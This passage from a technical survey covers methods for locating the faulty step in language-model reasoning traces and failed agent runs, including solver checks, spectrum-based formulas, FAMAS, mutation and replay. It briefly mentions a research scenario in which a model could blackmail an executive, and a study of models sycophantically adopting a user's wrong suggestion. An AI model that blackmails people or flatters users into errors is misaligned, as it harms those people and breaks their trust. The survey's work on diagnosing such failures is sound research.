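*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks steps while the model is still writing. The model divides each step into the facts it uses, any background assumptions and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 receives the facts, the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true together, the conclusion follows. GPT-4o-mini also checks whether the facts come from the problem. If a step scores too low, the model rewrites it using a short note about what went wrong. After two failed attempts, the system keeps the best version and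 continues.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and the share of its steps that failed verification fell from 37.3% to 19.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy hardly changed, from 81.0% to 81.1%, but its share of unverified steps fell from 62.7% to 54.8%.

On tax-law questions, checking only the source of the facts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 12.9 points from the solver alone. This check matters for misreadings like the one in the pens trace, and it depends on a language model.

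A correct step can fail verification. On a set of artificial deduction puzzles, Gemini answered 99% of the questions correctly without LogicTrack, yet 64% of its steps failed verification. Some of those steps may have been faulty, but a step would also fail if it was translated badly or if Z3 couldn't decide the question. Hu and colleagues report no accuracy for finding the first wrong step, so the first step LogicTrack rejects is at best a candidate.

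### What each family of methods needs

The main families of fault localization need different things from a model and its traces.

| Family | What it does | What it needs | What the oracle judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based | Compares failing runs with passing runs | Several runs of the same problem, including passing ones | Outcomes |
| Mutation-based | Changes one step and runs the rest again | Restarting from an edited prefix | Outcomes |
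| Delta debugging | Narrows down the difference between a passing and a failing run | A passing run, a failing run and restarts from a mixture of the two | Outcomes |
| Dependence tracing | Follows a visible error back to its source | Only the text | At least one wrong step |
| Checks at every step | Records each broken rule | Only the text, plus the rules | Individual steps |

To restart a model from a prefix, the user must be able to supply the beginning of its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) does this by placing an edited trace where the model's own reasoning would begin. For an agent, the user must also undo any later changes it made to files, web pages and accounts. Someone who has only a saved log can't do either, and has to rely on dependence tracing or checks.

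## Suspiciousness: comparing failing runs with passing runs

Tarantula is a spectrum-based fault localization method. These methods are named after the program spectrum, a record of which parts of a program each run executed. For a reasoning model, the record lists which steps each sampled trace contains.

### Ten samples of one problem

Suppose a model attempts the pens problem ten times and gets it wrong four times. In three of the failing runs, F1 to F3, it wrongly states that a pack costs $3, then continues as in the original trace and answers $1. In F4, it has the right price and finds $8 of change, but does not share the money and answers $8. One passing run, P1, also states that a pack costs $3, then rereads the problem, corrects the price and answers $4. The other five runs, P2 to P6, contain no mistakes.

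The coverage matrix has a row for each step and a column for each run, with a 1 wherever the run contains the step. The outcome vector, shown here as the last row, has a 1 for each run that failed.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: Maya needs 6 packs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2: a pack costs $3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
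| Step 3: the total is $18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of them gets $8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run failed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steps 4 and 5 of the original trace have the same row as step 3. Correct steps such as "the total is $12" also have rows, but these steps occur mostly in passing runs, so they rank low.

Zoeteweij and colleagues suggest thinking of the outcome vector as the record of an imaginary component that causes every failure. The task is then to find the real component whose record is most similar to the outcome vector. The row for step 3 differs from the outcome vector in one place, the row for step 2 in two places, and the row for step 1 in six.

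Most formulas measure this resemblance with four counts for each step:

- ef, the number of failing runs that contain the step
- nf, the number of failing runs that do not
- ep, the number of passing runs that contain it
- np, the number of passing runs that do not

For step 2, ef = 3, nf = 1, ep = 1 and np = 5. Four widely used formulas turn these counts into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = [ef / (ef + nf)] / [ef / (ef + nf) + ep / (ep + np)]

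Ochiai = ef / √[(ef + nf) × (ef + ep)]

DStar = ef² / (ep + nf)

Kulczynski2 = ½ × [ef / (ef + nf) + ef / (ef + ep)]

Tarantula is the score used earlier for the 13-line program. Kulczynski2 averages two shares: how many of the failing runs contain the step, and how many of the runs with the step fail. Ochiai takes the geometric mean of the same two shares. DStar divides the square of ef by the number of runs in which the step's row and the outcome vector disagree. (Its exponent can be changed, but 2 is the usual choice.)

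| Step | ef | ep | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: Maya needs 6 packs | 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.67 | 0.70 |
| Step 2: a pack costs $3 | 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 0.75 |
| Steps 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 9.00 | 0.88 |
| Each of them gets $8 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

### Why the consequence outranks the mistake

All four formulas rank step 3 above step 2, although step 3 only multiplies by the wrong price that step 2 supplies. Both steps occur in the same three failing runs, but step 2 also occurs in a passing run, P1. Any formula that lowers a step's score for appearing in passing runs will therefore rank step 3 higher.

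The problem grows as the model gets better at correcting its own mistakes. If three of the six passing runs contained the misreading and corrected it, step 2's Ochiai score would fall to 0.61, below the 0.63 of the correct step 1.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 have identical rows, so no formula can tell them apart. Choosing the earliest of them gives step 3, one step after the mistake, because step 2 isn't part of the tie. If P1 had never mentioned the $3 price, steps 2 to 5 would all score 0.87 and the earliest would be the mistake. Choosing the earliest tied step therefore works when no sampled run recovers from the mistake. In the pens trace, a reader can easily find the source of the $3 by looking back one line from step 3. In a long trace the source may be far away, and finding it requires following the dependences between steps.

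The same thing happens in ordinary programs. In an example from *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023), a faulty branch sends three failing tests through a correct statement that no passing test executes. Tarantula gives the correct statement a score of 1.00, and Ochiai and DStar also rank it first.

### What theory says about the formulas

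Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas, many borrowed from other fields, such as Jaccard's from botany. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao compared more than thirty in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis*, using a very small program with two if-else branches, four statements and one bug. The buggy statement gives the wrong result only some of the time, and the first branch adds noise because it is unrelated to the failure. They scored each formula on all possible combinations of test runs, or on a large random sample when there were too many.

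With 20 tests, Tarantula ranked the bug first 75.7% of the time, Ochiai 84.9% and Kulczynski2 86.3%, counting ties as partial successes. Twenty is also a typical number of runs in the agent studies. The best possible score was 88.0%, and Naish and colleagues proved that a simple formula, O, achieves it. O gives a statement −1 if any failing test missed it, and otherwise np, the number of passing tests that missed it. If a program has only one bug, every failing test must execute the buggy statement, so a statement that any failing test missed cannot be the buggy one. The buggy statement tends to be executed by fewer passing tests than the remaining statements. *Doric* (2018) calls a formula single-fault optimal if it ranks every element that occurs in all failing runs above every element that does not.

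*A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) reaches the same ranking from probabilities. It assumes that there is one fault, that a test which executes the fault fails with probability p, and that a test which misses the fault never fails. If every element is equally likely to be faulty at the start, then

P(element is the fault | results) ∝ 0^nf × 1^np × p^ef × (1 − p)^ep.

If any failing run lacks the element, nf is at least 1 and the product is 0. The remaining elements all have the same ef, so the one that occurs in the fewest passing runs ranks first.

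This reasoning gives a bad answer on the ten pens samples. F4 failed for a different reason and contains none of steps 2 to 5, so those steps get a probability of 0. Only step 1 occurs in every failing run, so by this reasoning it must be the mistake. Naish and colleagues also define a milder formula, Op, which ranks elements by ef and uses ep only to break ties. It ranks step 1 first too. If F4 is removed, the theory's assumptions about failing runs hold, but Op ranks step 3 first and step 2 second, even though step 2 is the mistake and step 3 is its consequence.

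Yoo, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow*, prove that no formula does at least as well as every other on all programs. One formula can still do better on average, and *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) found that Kulczynski2 did best overall on its collection of programs. But the choice of formula matters less than what the rows of the matrix contain, and for reasoning traces someone first has to decide what counts as the same row across traces.

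### Recognizing the same step in different words

A model that misreads the price may write "a pack costs $3" in one run, "packs are three dollars each" in another and "price per pack: 3" in a third. These statements have to share a row, while "a pack costs $2" needs its own, even though it differs from the first by only one character.

Grouping steps too broadly or too narrowly can hide the fault. If a clustering method treats every statement of the pack price as the same step, that step occurs in all ten runs and has an Ochiai score of 0.63, the same as step 1. The score then no longer distinguishes the misreading from the correct price. If the method instead keeps every wording separate, each version of the misreading may occur in just one failing run and score 0.50, which ranks it below the correct step 1.

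For agents, Ge and colleagues do the matching with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B. It processes each log in small chunks and converts every entry into a triple of agent, action and resulting state, such as a web agent, a search and the page returned. The system groups the triples by agent, then the model groups those whose actions and states mean the same thing, and one representative replaces each group. Including the state matters because two searches can return very different pages.

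This is harder for mathematical reasoning, where the model has no tools to call and one sign or digit can change what a step means. A step may also depend on an earlier definition, as "n = 18" depends on how the solution defined n at the start, so its text alone isn't enough to place it in a row.

### Replaying a failed agent run

FAMAS, by Ge and colleagues, was the first method to use a spectrum to find the responsible action in a failed run by several agents. In their example, the agents are asked for the volume of a fish bag in a university paper. They search with a poor description at step 3, get wrong results, and repeat the error at step 21. When the task is run again, the failing runs tend to contain this search, while the successful runs tend to contain a better one. A language model that read the original log wrongly identified a later, unrelated entry containing the words "Error"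 and "file not found" as the cause.

After 20 replays and the clustering just described, FAMAS scores each triple as

S = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ).

K is Kulczynski2 with a discount for repetition. A run that contains the triple f times adds 0.9^(f − 1) to the count instead of 1. β is the triple's share of everything its agent did across all runs, and γ is the fraction of runs with that agent that contain the triple. These two terms keep rarely used agents from being overlooked. The last term, α, depends only on the failed run being diagnosed and equals 1 plus the logarithm of f to the base 1/0.9, where f is the number of times the triple occurs in that run.

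Because of α, repetition in the failed run can easily outweigh the comparison between failing and passing runs. An action that occurs once has α = 1 and one that occurs twice has α = 7.6, while the other three terms multiply to at most 4. This helps when an agent retries a bad search, but it also raises the score of a correct action that the agent has to repeat.

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on the 184 failed runs in Who&When. Of these, 126 came from automatically generated systems and had at most 10 steps. The other 58 came from one hand-built system and had up to 65 steps. The table shows how often each method ranked the responsible action first, without ties.

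| Method | Generated systems (126 runs) | Hand-built system (58 runs) | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.06% | 4.16% | 14.36% |
| GPT-4o judging one step at a time, given the answer | 25.51% | 7.02% | 19.68% |
| Plain Ochiai | 19.84% | 25.86% | 21.74% |
| FAMAS | 23.81% | 41.38% | 29.35% |

On the short runs, a judge given the right answer did slightly better than FAMAS, as did a second way of prompting the judge that repeatedly halves the log (23.98%). Plain Ochiai was barely better than chance. Almost all of FAMAS's advantage comes from the hand-built system. On that system, FAMAS was most accurate on logs of 12 to 37 steps and less accurate on longer ones, which is discouraging for reasoning traces with hundreds of steps.

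The comparison with the judge is also somewhat uneven. A judge has to name a step, while FAMAS has to name a triple, which can stand for several steps. In the fish-bag example, the searches at steps 3 and 21 could count as one. Merging steps leaves fewer candidates, so a randomly chosen triple would probably be right more often than a randomly chosen step, especially in long logs.

Most of the improvement over standard formulas comes from the treatment of repetition. With Kulczynski2 alone, FAMAS found 39 of the 184 actions. The full formula found 54, but this fell to 43 when Ge and colleagues removed the terms that depend on the 0.9 setting. They tried several values of that setting on the same 184 runs, and 0.9 was among the best, so the full formula's 29.35% may be slightly too high. With the lowest value they tried, FAMAS still found 47.

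An average diagnosis takes 105 minutes, much of it spent running the agents again. Replays took 21 of 38 minutes for the generated systems and 136 of 248 for the hand-built one, where turning the logs into triples took another 103. Using fewer replays would save much of this time but reduce accuracy modestly. The method found 46 actions on average with five replays, 47.6 with ten and 50.8 with fifteen.

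The formula would need changes before it could work on a single model's reasoning. None of the ten pens samples repeats a step, so α is always 1. With only one agent, γ becomes the share of all runs that contain the step, which raises the scores of common steps whether the runs pass or fail. If the ten runs have 51 steps in total, step 1, which is correct, gets the highest score at 1.67, followed by step 3 at 1.20 and step 2 at 1.13.

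### Agent roles and positions in the run

Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology tried simpler spectra on HyperAgent, a system whose agents plan, search, edit and run code. Both used software issues with an automatic test of the final result, so each run was reliably labeled as passing or failing. But both relied on a language model's judgment for the location of the fault.

Nguyen (2026), in *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for the role at fault instead of the step. Roles keep their names from run to run, so they can be compared without matching wording. But nearly every role takes part in every run, which would fill the matrix almost entirely with 1s. Nguyen therefore replaced the 1s with weights based on how many messages a role sent, or on how many of its messages resembled the final code.

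The test had five tasks with 20 runs each. The version based on resemblance to the code picked the most-blamed role in three of the five tasks, and the versions based on message counts did so in one or two. No version reliably found the top three roles, and the best one never did. With the resemblance version, Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar gave identical results. Using all 20 runs was sometimes worse than using 10 or 15. With only five tasks, a single success changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the thesis is more useful as a guide to setting up such a test than as evidence of how well the method works.

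*Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?* (Schouwenaars, 2026) adds position to the matrix. Each row stands for a role, a type of action and the part of the run where the action occurs, so a planner's instruction near the beginning gets a different row from the same kind of instruction near the end. When Schouwenaars divided every run into 39 equal parts, the top-ranked pair of role and action accounted for 27.8% of the labelled faults, averaged over three tasks. The figure was 1.4% without any division, and a perfect ranking would have reached 31.9%. Three other ways of dividing the runs scored between 0% and 10%. He chose the number of parts after seeing the results, so the gain may shrink on new tasks. Still, the result suggests that position can be useful for more than breaking ties.

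Schouwenaars says he had to collect 342 new runs because Who&When contains only failed runs, and other public collections either have the same limitation or spread their runs over too many systems and tasks.

### Recording broken rules instead of steps

A spectrum can also record which conditions a run violates. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this for bugs that don't change which lines of code execute. A language model writes conditions that should hold at particular places in the code, and the system checks them during every test. The matrix has a 1 wherever a test violates a condition, and each condition gets an Ochiai score.

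Their example is a function that turns numbers into probabilities. It should subtract the largest number from each input, but line 5 adds it. All four tests run the same lines, and only the two with large inputs fail. One condition requires that the shifted values after line 5 not be positive. All four tests violate it, because the bug is present even when the answer is right, so its score is 2 / √(2 × 4) = 0.71. Another condition requires the function's outputs to lie between 0 and 1. Only the two failing tests violate it, so it scores 1.00. As in the pens example, the condition that detects the symptom scores higher than the one that detects the cause.

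SemLoc addresses this problem in two ways. It gives less weight to conditions checked at the end of a function, which reduces the symptom's score to 0.30 and the cause's to 0.42. It also has the model rewrite the suspected line, then reruns the tests to see whether the failure disappears.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 809 real bugs. In 185 of the programs, ordinary coverage tied the faulty line with at least half of the lines that ran. On these programs, Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in 2.2% of cases using coverage and 40.9% using broken conditions. But over all the programs, a language model given the same information in a single prompt did as well as the complete system (82.0% against 81.4%). SemLoc's advantage is that 68.4% of its top answers come with a repair that passes the tests, and 93.6% of those answers are correct.

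The same idea could help with reasoning traces. The rule suggested earlier, that every price must match one in the problem, would catch the $3 price in any wording, so we wouldn't need to group sentences by meaning. In the pens samples, F1, F2, F3 and P1 break this rule, so its score is 0.75, the same as step 2's. A rule about the final amount could still outrank it.

### Do failing runs repeat the same mistake?

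All of these methods assume that a mistake in one failing run will also occur in others. Ge and colleagues state this as an observation and illustrate it with the fish-bag search, but they don't measure how often it happens.

Suppose a mistake occurs in a share r of the failing runs and in no passing run. Its Ochiai score is √r, while a harmless step that occurs in every run scores √f, where f is the share of all runs that fail. The mistake ranks above the harmless step only if r is greater than f, and the same condition holds for Kulczynski2. In the pens example f is 0.4, so the forgotten division in F4, with r = 0.25, ranks below step 1. If the model fails a problem 80% of the time, a mistake must recur in more than 80% of the failures to rank above such a step. The method therefore needs the most repetition on hard problems, where people most want help.

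In the one task that Nguyen's thesis describes in detail, 11 of 20 runs failed (55%), and the judge blamed the most suspicious role in 5 of those 11 (45%). If each mistake belongs to one role, no single mistake recurred in more than 5 of the failures. Nguyen suggests that one reason extra runs didn't help is that the judge may have been inconsistent, but different runs may also have failed for different reasons.

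Tarantula handles one-off slips better. It gives "each of them gets $8" the maximum score of 1.00 because no passing run contains that step. But it gives the same score to any step that occurs only in failing runs. A long failing trace will contain many harmless remarks and detours that appear in no other sample, and all of them will tie with the slip.

If every sample makes the same mistake, there is no correct run to compare with. For example, if all ten runs repeat the original pens trace, Ochiai gives each of its five steps a score of 1.00, and choosing the earliest selects step 1, even though that step is correct.

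When different runs fail for different reasons, the common causes can hide the rarer ones. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults* introduces FLITSR, a method that takes the highest-ranked element, sets aside all failing tests that execute it, and ranks the elements again using the remaining tests. It repeats this until no failing tests are left, then drops any element that isn't needed to account for the failures. In the example with the faulty branch, this removes the correct statement from the list and puts the three faults at the top, though one is tied with a statement that always runs with it. On large collections of programs with several faults, FLITSR often left programmers with 30% to 90% fewer correct elements to inspect, although the gains varied a lot between projects.

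On the pens samples, FLITSR would first select steps 3 to 5, which tie, and set aside F1, F2 and F3. F4 would be the only failure left, and "each of them gets $8" would now rank first with a score of 1.00. FLITSR would find the slip that plain Ochiai missed. It would still never select step 2, because selecting steps 3 to 5 already sets aside every run that failed after the misreading.

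## Intervention: changing one step and running again

Comparing whole runs shows only which steps occur together with failure, so it could not separate the misreading in the pens trace from its consequences. Changing a step and running again gives more direct evidence of what caused the failure. Software engineers do this to programs in mutation-based fault localization.

### Mutating a program

A tool makes a small edit to one statement, such as swapping a variable or reversing a comparison, and runs all the tests on the edited program, called a mutant. A test kills the mutant if the edit changes the test's outcome. Most statements have several mutants, so a method scores each mutant and then combines the scores for each statement.

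Pearson, Campos and colleagues, in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, compare two well-known methods, MUSE and Metallaxis. MUSE gives a mutant m the score

M(m) = f(m) − (F / P) × p(m),

where f(m) is the number of failing tests that pass on the mutant and p(m) is the number of passing tests that fail on it. F and P are the totals of these counts over all mutants. A statement's score is the average over its mutants. The reasoning is that an edit to a correct statement will usually break something, while an edit to the faulty statement may happen to repair it. Edits break tests far more often than they repair them, so the factor F/P puts the two counts on the same scale.

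Metallaxis uses the Ochiai formula, but counts the tests that kill a mutant instead of the runs that contain a step:

M(m) = f′(m) / √[T × (f′(m) + p(m))].

T is the number of failing tests. f′(m) includes any failing test whose outcome changes, even if only the error message is different. A mutant of the faulty statement should affect the same tests as the fault does. A statement gets the highest score among its mutants because one closely matching mutant is enough evidence.

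Here are four mutants of the 13-line program from the Tarantula example, where line 7 sets m to y instead of x and the failing input is 2, 1, 3.

| Mutant | Failing test | Passing tests that now fail (of 5) | MUSE | Metallaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 7 sets m to x | Passes | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Line 7 sets m to z | Prints 3, still wrong | 1 | −0.33 | 0.71 |
| Line 6 checks whether x > z | Prints 3, still wrong | 2 | −0.67 | 0.58 |
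| Line 13 prints x | Passes | 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Line 7 scores 0.33 under MUSE and 1.00 under Metallaxis, so both methods rank it first.

These methods take a lot of computing time because they run the test suite separately for every mutant. Pearson and colleagues needed over 100,000 CPU-hours for 3,390 faults, or about 30 CPU-hours per fault, even after optimizations that cut the running time more than tenfold. Metallaxis and MUSE still did worse on 310 real faults than any of the five spectrum-based formulas in the comparison. One weakness is that a tool cannot mutate every statement. For example, deleting a return statement may stop the program from compiling. About 10% of the real faults in their collection involve a statement that the tool cannot mutate.

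A mutant of a correct line can also mislead. Line 13 has no fault, but changing it to print x happens to give the right output for 2, 1, 3. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FLIMs*, use the term "interference mutant" for a mutant of correct code that failing tests kill. They sort the causes by the four stages through which a fault becomes visible: a test reaches the statement, the statement produces a wrong state, that state spreads to the output, and the test checks the output. They then trained language models to recognize interference mutants and reduced the influence of these mutants on the scores. Their method ranked the faulty code first for 96 of 395 real faults, compared with an average of 52 for the methods they tested against.

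*Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) scores each piece of code using its responsibility for the failure. If changing a piece of code repairs the failing test only when k other pieces change too, its responsibility is 1/(1 + k). A change that only alters how the test fails gives a lower value, 0.5 if it needs no other changes and 0.5/(0.5 + k) otherwise. The method multiplies this value by the share of passing tests that still pass, reduces it further for large edits, and gives each piece of code the highest score from any change to it. Before the reduction for size, the repair of line 7 scores 1.0 and the misleading mutant of line 13 scores 0.4. With the same mutants, the tool ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than earlier mutation-based tools. A version that chooses its own mutants needed 2.6 times fewer of them and remained competitive.

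Responsibility also suits the pens trace with two independent mistakes, where correcting either one alone still gives a wrong answer. Correcting both repairs the run, so k = 1 and each mistake has a responsibility of 1/2.

### Two ways to change a step

After editing a step in a trace, the experimenter has to decide what happens to the later steps, because a trace is finished text and does not run again as a program does.

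Suppose someone corrects the price in step 2 of the pens trace to $2 and keeps the later text. Step 3 still gives a total of $18 and step 5 still answers $1, so the outcome doesn't show the edit's effect. One can still measure whether the later text depends on step 2, because the corrected price should lower the probability the model assigns to "the total is $18". In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) similarly hide one sentence from the model and measure how its predictions for each later sentence change.

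The alternative is to change a step and have the model regenerate everything after it. The experimenter can supply the new step, or delete the old one and let the model write another. Deleting step k and everything after it gives the prefix of k − 1 steps, so the share of successful continuations is the prefix success rate. With the rates assumed earlier for the pens problem, the results might look like this:

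| Regenerate from | Text that stays | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The problem | 0.9 |
| Step 2 | The problem and step 1 | 0.9 |
| Step 3 | The problem and steps 1 and 2 | 0.1 |
| Step 4 | The problem and steps 1 to 3 | 0.1 |
| Step 5 | The problem and steps 1 to 4 | 0.1 |

Regenerating from step 1 repairs the run as often as regenerating from step 2, because both remove the misreading. A search for the earliest successful repair would therefore stop at step 1, even though step 1 contains no error. The search should instead find the last step from which regeneration still restores success, which here is step 2. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same rule for agents. Resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so even an irrelevant early step appears to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero,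 though the evidence so far comes from artificial examples with a known cause.

The prefix success rate drops at the last successful restart. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines the drop at a step as the rate before the step minus the rate after it. In a failed run, the rate starts at the model's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0, so the drops minus any rises add up to the starting rate. In the pens trace, the rate falls from 0.9 to 0, dropping by 0.8 at step 2 and by 0.1 at step 5, when the answer becomes final.

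### How many continuations are enough

With N continuations and a true success rate of p, the standard error of the measured rate is √[p(1 − p)/N]. A drop is the difference between two measured rates, so its standard error combines the errors of both.

| Quantity | Standard error, 16 continuations | Standard error, 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| A rate of 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| A rate of 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
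| A drop from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Sixteen continuations per prefix are more than enough to detect the drop in the pens trace. But with 16 continuations, a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 is barely larger than its standard error. With 64, the same drop is a little over twice its standard error.

Long traces need more continuations per prefix, because each extra step is another chance for a misleading result. Suppose the true rate stays near 0.5 throughout a trace of 124 sentences, the average length for DeepSeek-R1 in one of the experiments described earlier. The largest apparent drop would still typically be about 0.45 with 16 continuations per prefix and 0.22 with 64. Measuring every prefix would take nearly 2,000 continuations at 16 per prefix and nearly 8,000 at 64, although a binary search would need far fewer.

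Low rates are uncertain too. The true rate could still be as high as 17% if none of 16 continuations succeeds, or about 5% if none of 64 does. The 10% limit that Subhnil and colleagues use for a lost trace allows one success in 16. A prefix with a true rate of 20% would fall below that limit about 14% of the time, so it makes sense to require, as they do, that every later tested prefix also has a low rate.

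### Repairing agent runs

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected errors in agent runs by trying to repair them. Agents often make several attempts in one run, each with a new plan, so GPT-4o divides the log into attempts and names a suspected step in each. It then rewrites the instruction or plan at that step. The agents rerun from each edit three times, with everything before it unchanged. These reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from the hand-built part of Who&When, 27.5% on easier tasks of the same general kind, and 49.0% on grade-school mathematics.

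Ma, Zhang and colleagues call a suspicion validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and refuted if the agents mostly carry out the edit but make almost no further progress. Of 171 edits on the Who&When tasks, 27 were validated, 31 refuted and 8 partly validated. The other 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not or could not follow the new instruction. One web agent, for example, was supposed to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only once. A rerun can also fail because a new error replaces the original one. *CUADebug* (2026), which reruns failed computer tasks, counts these cases separately.

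A successful rerun is not conclusive either, because the agents might have succeeded without the edit. The mathematics system had solved 91% of its problems at the first attempt, so many of its failures may have been due to chance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues compare their method with two others that ask a model to criticize and revise its work. Neither repaired any of 26 failed tasks, but this comparison doesn't measure how often an unedited rerun would succeed.

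*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests agents that handle refunds, recalls and damage reports in a simulated online shop. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and supplies a replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step, then the agent continues five times from the new action and, as a control, five times from its original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

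The control, which replayed the original action at a random step, succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis selected failures that agents rarely recovered from when restarted at an early point. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. Models gained an average of 48.1 points when they chose the step that most other models chose, and still gained 30.5 when they chose a different one. An effective repair therefore doesn't have to be at the original mistake, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge.

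An edit can also help by giving the agent new information. If someone inserts the correct price just before step 5 of the pens trace, the model may still reach the correct answer of $4, so the last successful repair would be at step 5 rather than at the misreading. Choosing the last step where a repair succeeds works only if the model regenerates without such help. Canale and Soulis limit this help by removing free text from the replacement action, so that the diagnosing model can't pass the agent a plan.

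*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses repairs to produce training data. DeepSeek-R1 receives a failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. It corrects the first step, and the agents rerun everything after it. If the run still fails, DeepSeek-R1 corrects the second step instead, and so on until a run succeeds. The step corrected in that run becomes the label. This search can stop too early. In the pens example, any sensible rewording of step 1 would lead to the right answer nine times in ten, so the search would usually stop there. A control run with the original step would reveal this, but the procedure does not include one.

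Zhang, Wang and colleagues also corrupt steps in successful runs and keep the runs that then fail. The two methods produced over 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems. A small model trained on these labels finds the wrong step from the log alone, without rerunning anything. When it wasn't given the task's correct answer, it identified the labelled step in 20.7% of the hand-built runs in Who&When and 37.3% of the generated ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025, reached 19.0% and 38.8%.

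All these methods assume that the agent continues from the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states lacked the position of the random number generator, and saving it too removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. A trace without tools is easier to restore because the model continues only from the text.

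### Measuring the influence of each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues applied the second intervention to every sentence of 20 traces, up to the point where the model had settled on an answer. They chose ten mathematics problems that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and they generated 100 continuations for each sentence. They then compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence with those when it wrote one with a different meaning instead. They defined the sentence's importance as the distance between these two distributions of answers.

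Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. Calculations had less, and Bogdan and colleagues suggest that earlier sentences often determine them. Interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately takes less compute, but it makes calculations appear to matter most. This test underrates early plans because the model has no chance to carry them out.

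Importance alone doesn't identify an error, because a sentence that corrects the answer can score as high as one that makes it wrong. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) also tests whether a sentence helps or hurts, in order to find the one that commits a model to a user's wrong suggestion. It deletes each sentence in turn, regenerates the rest and checks whether correct answers become more common. Any increase is the amount by which that sentence lowered the prefix success rate.

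Deleting a sentence may not remove its content for long. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often write the same idea again later, so the researchers resample repeatedly until it no longer reappears. If a model misread the price of the pens in most attempts, resampling step 2 would usually bring back the $3 price, and the success rate would remain low. Someone could supply the correct price instead, but a sentence the model didn't write may have little effect. In a scenario where a model could blackmail an executive, handwritten sentences left the surrounding reasoning unchanged in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences that the model itself had sampled. A repair may therefore fail only because the model ignored the correction. It would be safer to sample many versions of the step and continue from a correct one.

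### Recovery, weak models and unused steps

A wrong step does not lower the success rate much if the model usually recovers. In one setting of *Prefix Executability* (2026), agents took an invalid step in 190 of 200 tasks and still completed 138 of those 190. By contrast, *ASCENT* (2026) gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, clinical cases to work through in stages. The model formed a wrong impression at some stage in 275 cases and recovered in none of them. One likely reason for the difference is that a rejected tool call produces an error message, while a wrong medical impression may get no such feedback.

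Partial recovery can also move the apparent location of the error. Suppose the model rereads the pens problem in half of the continuations after step 2, but never after calculating the $18 total. The success rate then falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at step 2 and to 0 at step 3. Regeneration from step 3 still succeeds almost half the time, so the last successful restart is one step after the mistake.

Finding that later step may be enough for someone trying to prevent failures, but someone labelling steps needs to find the misreading itself. This may become harder because developers want models to recover from errors more often. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), for example, trains models to recover by starting them from the beginnings of incorrect solutions.

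A weak model creates the opposite problem, since it may fail even from a correct prefix. If it solves a problem only 5% of the time, and no step improves its chances, a mistake can lower the rate by at most 5 percentage points, which is less than twice the standard error with 64 continuations. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed traces from the last valid segment and found that just over 20% of them could still reach a correct solution.

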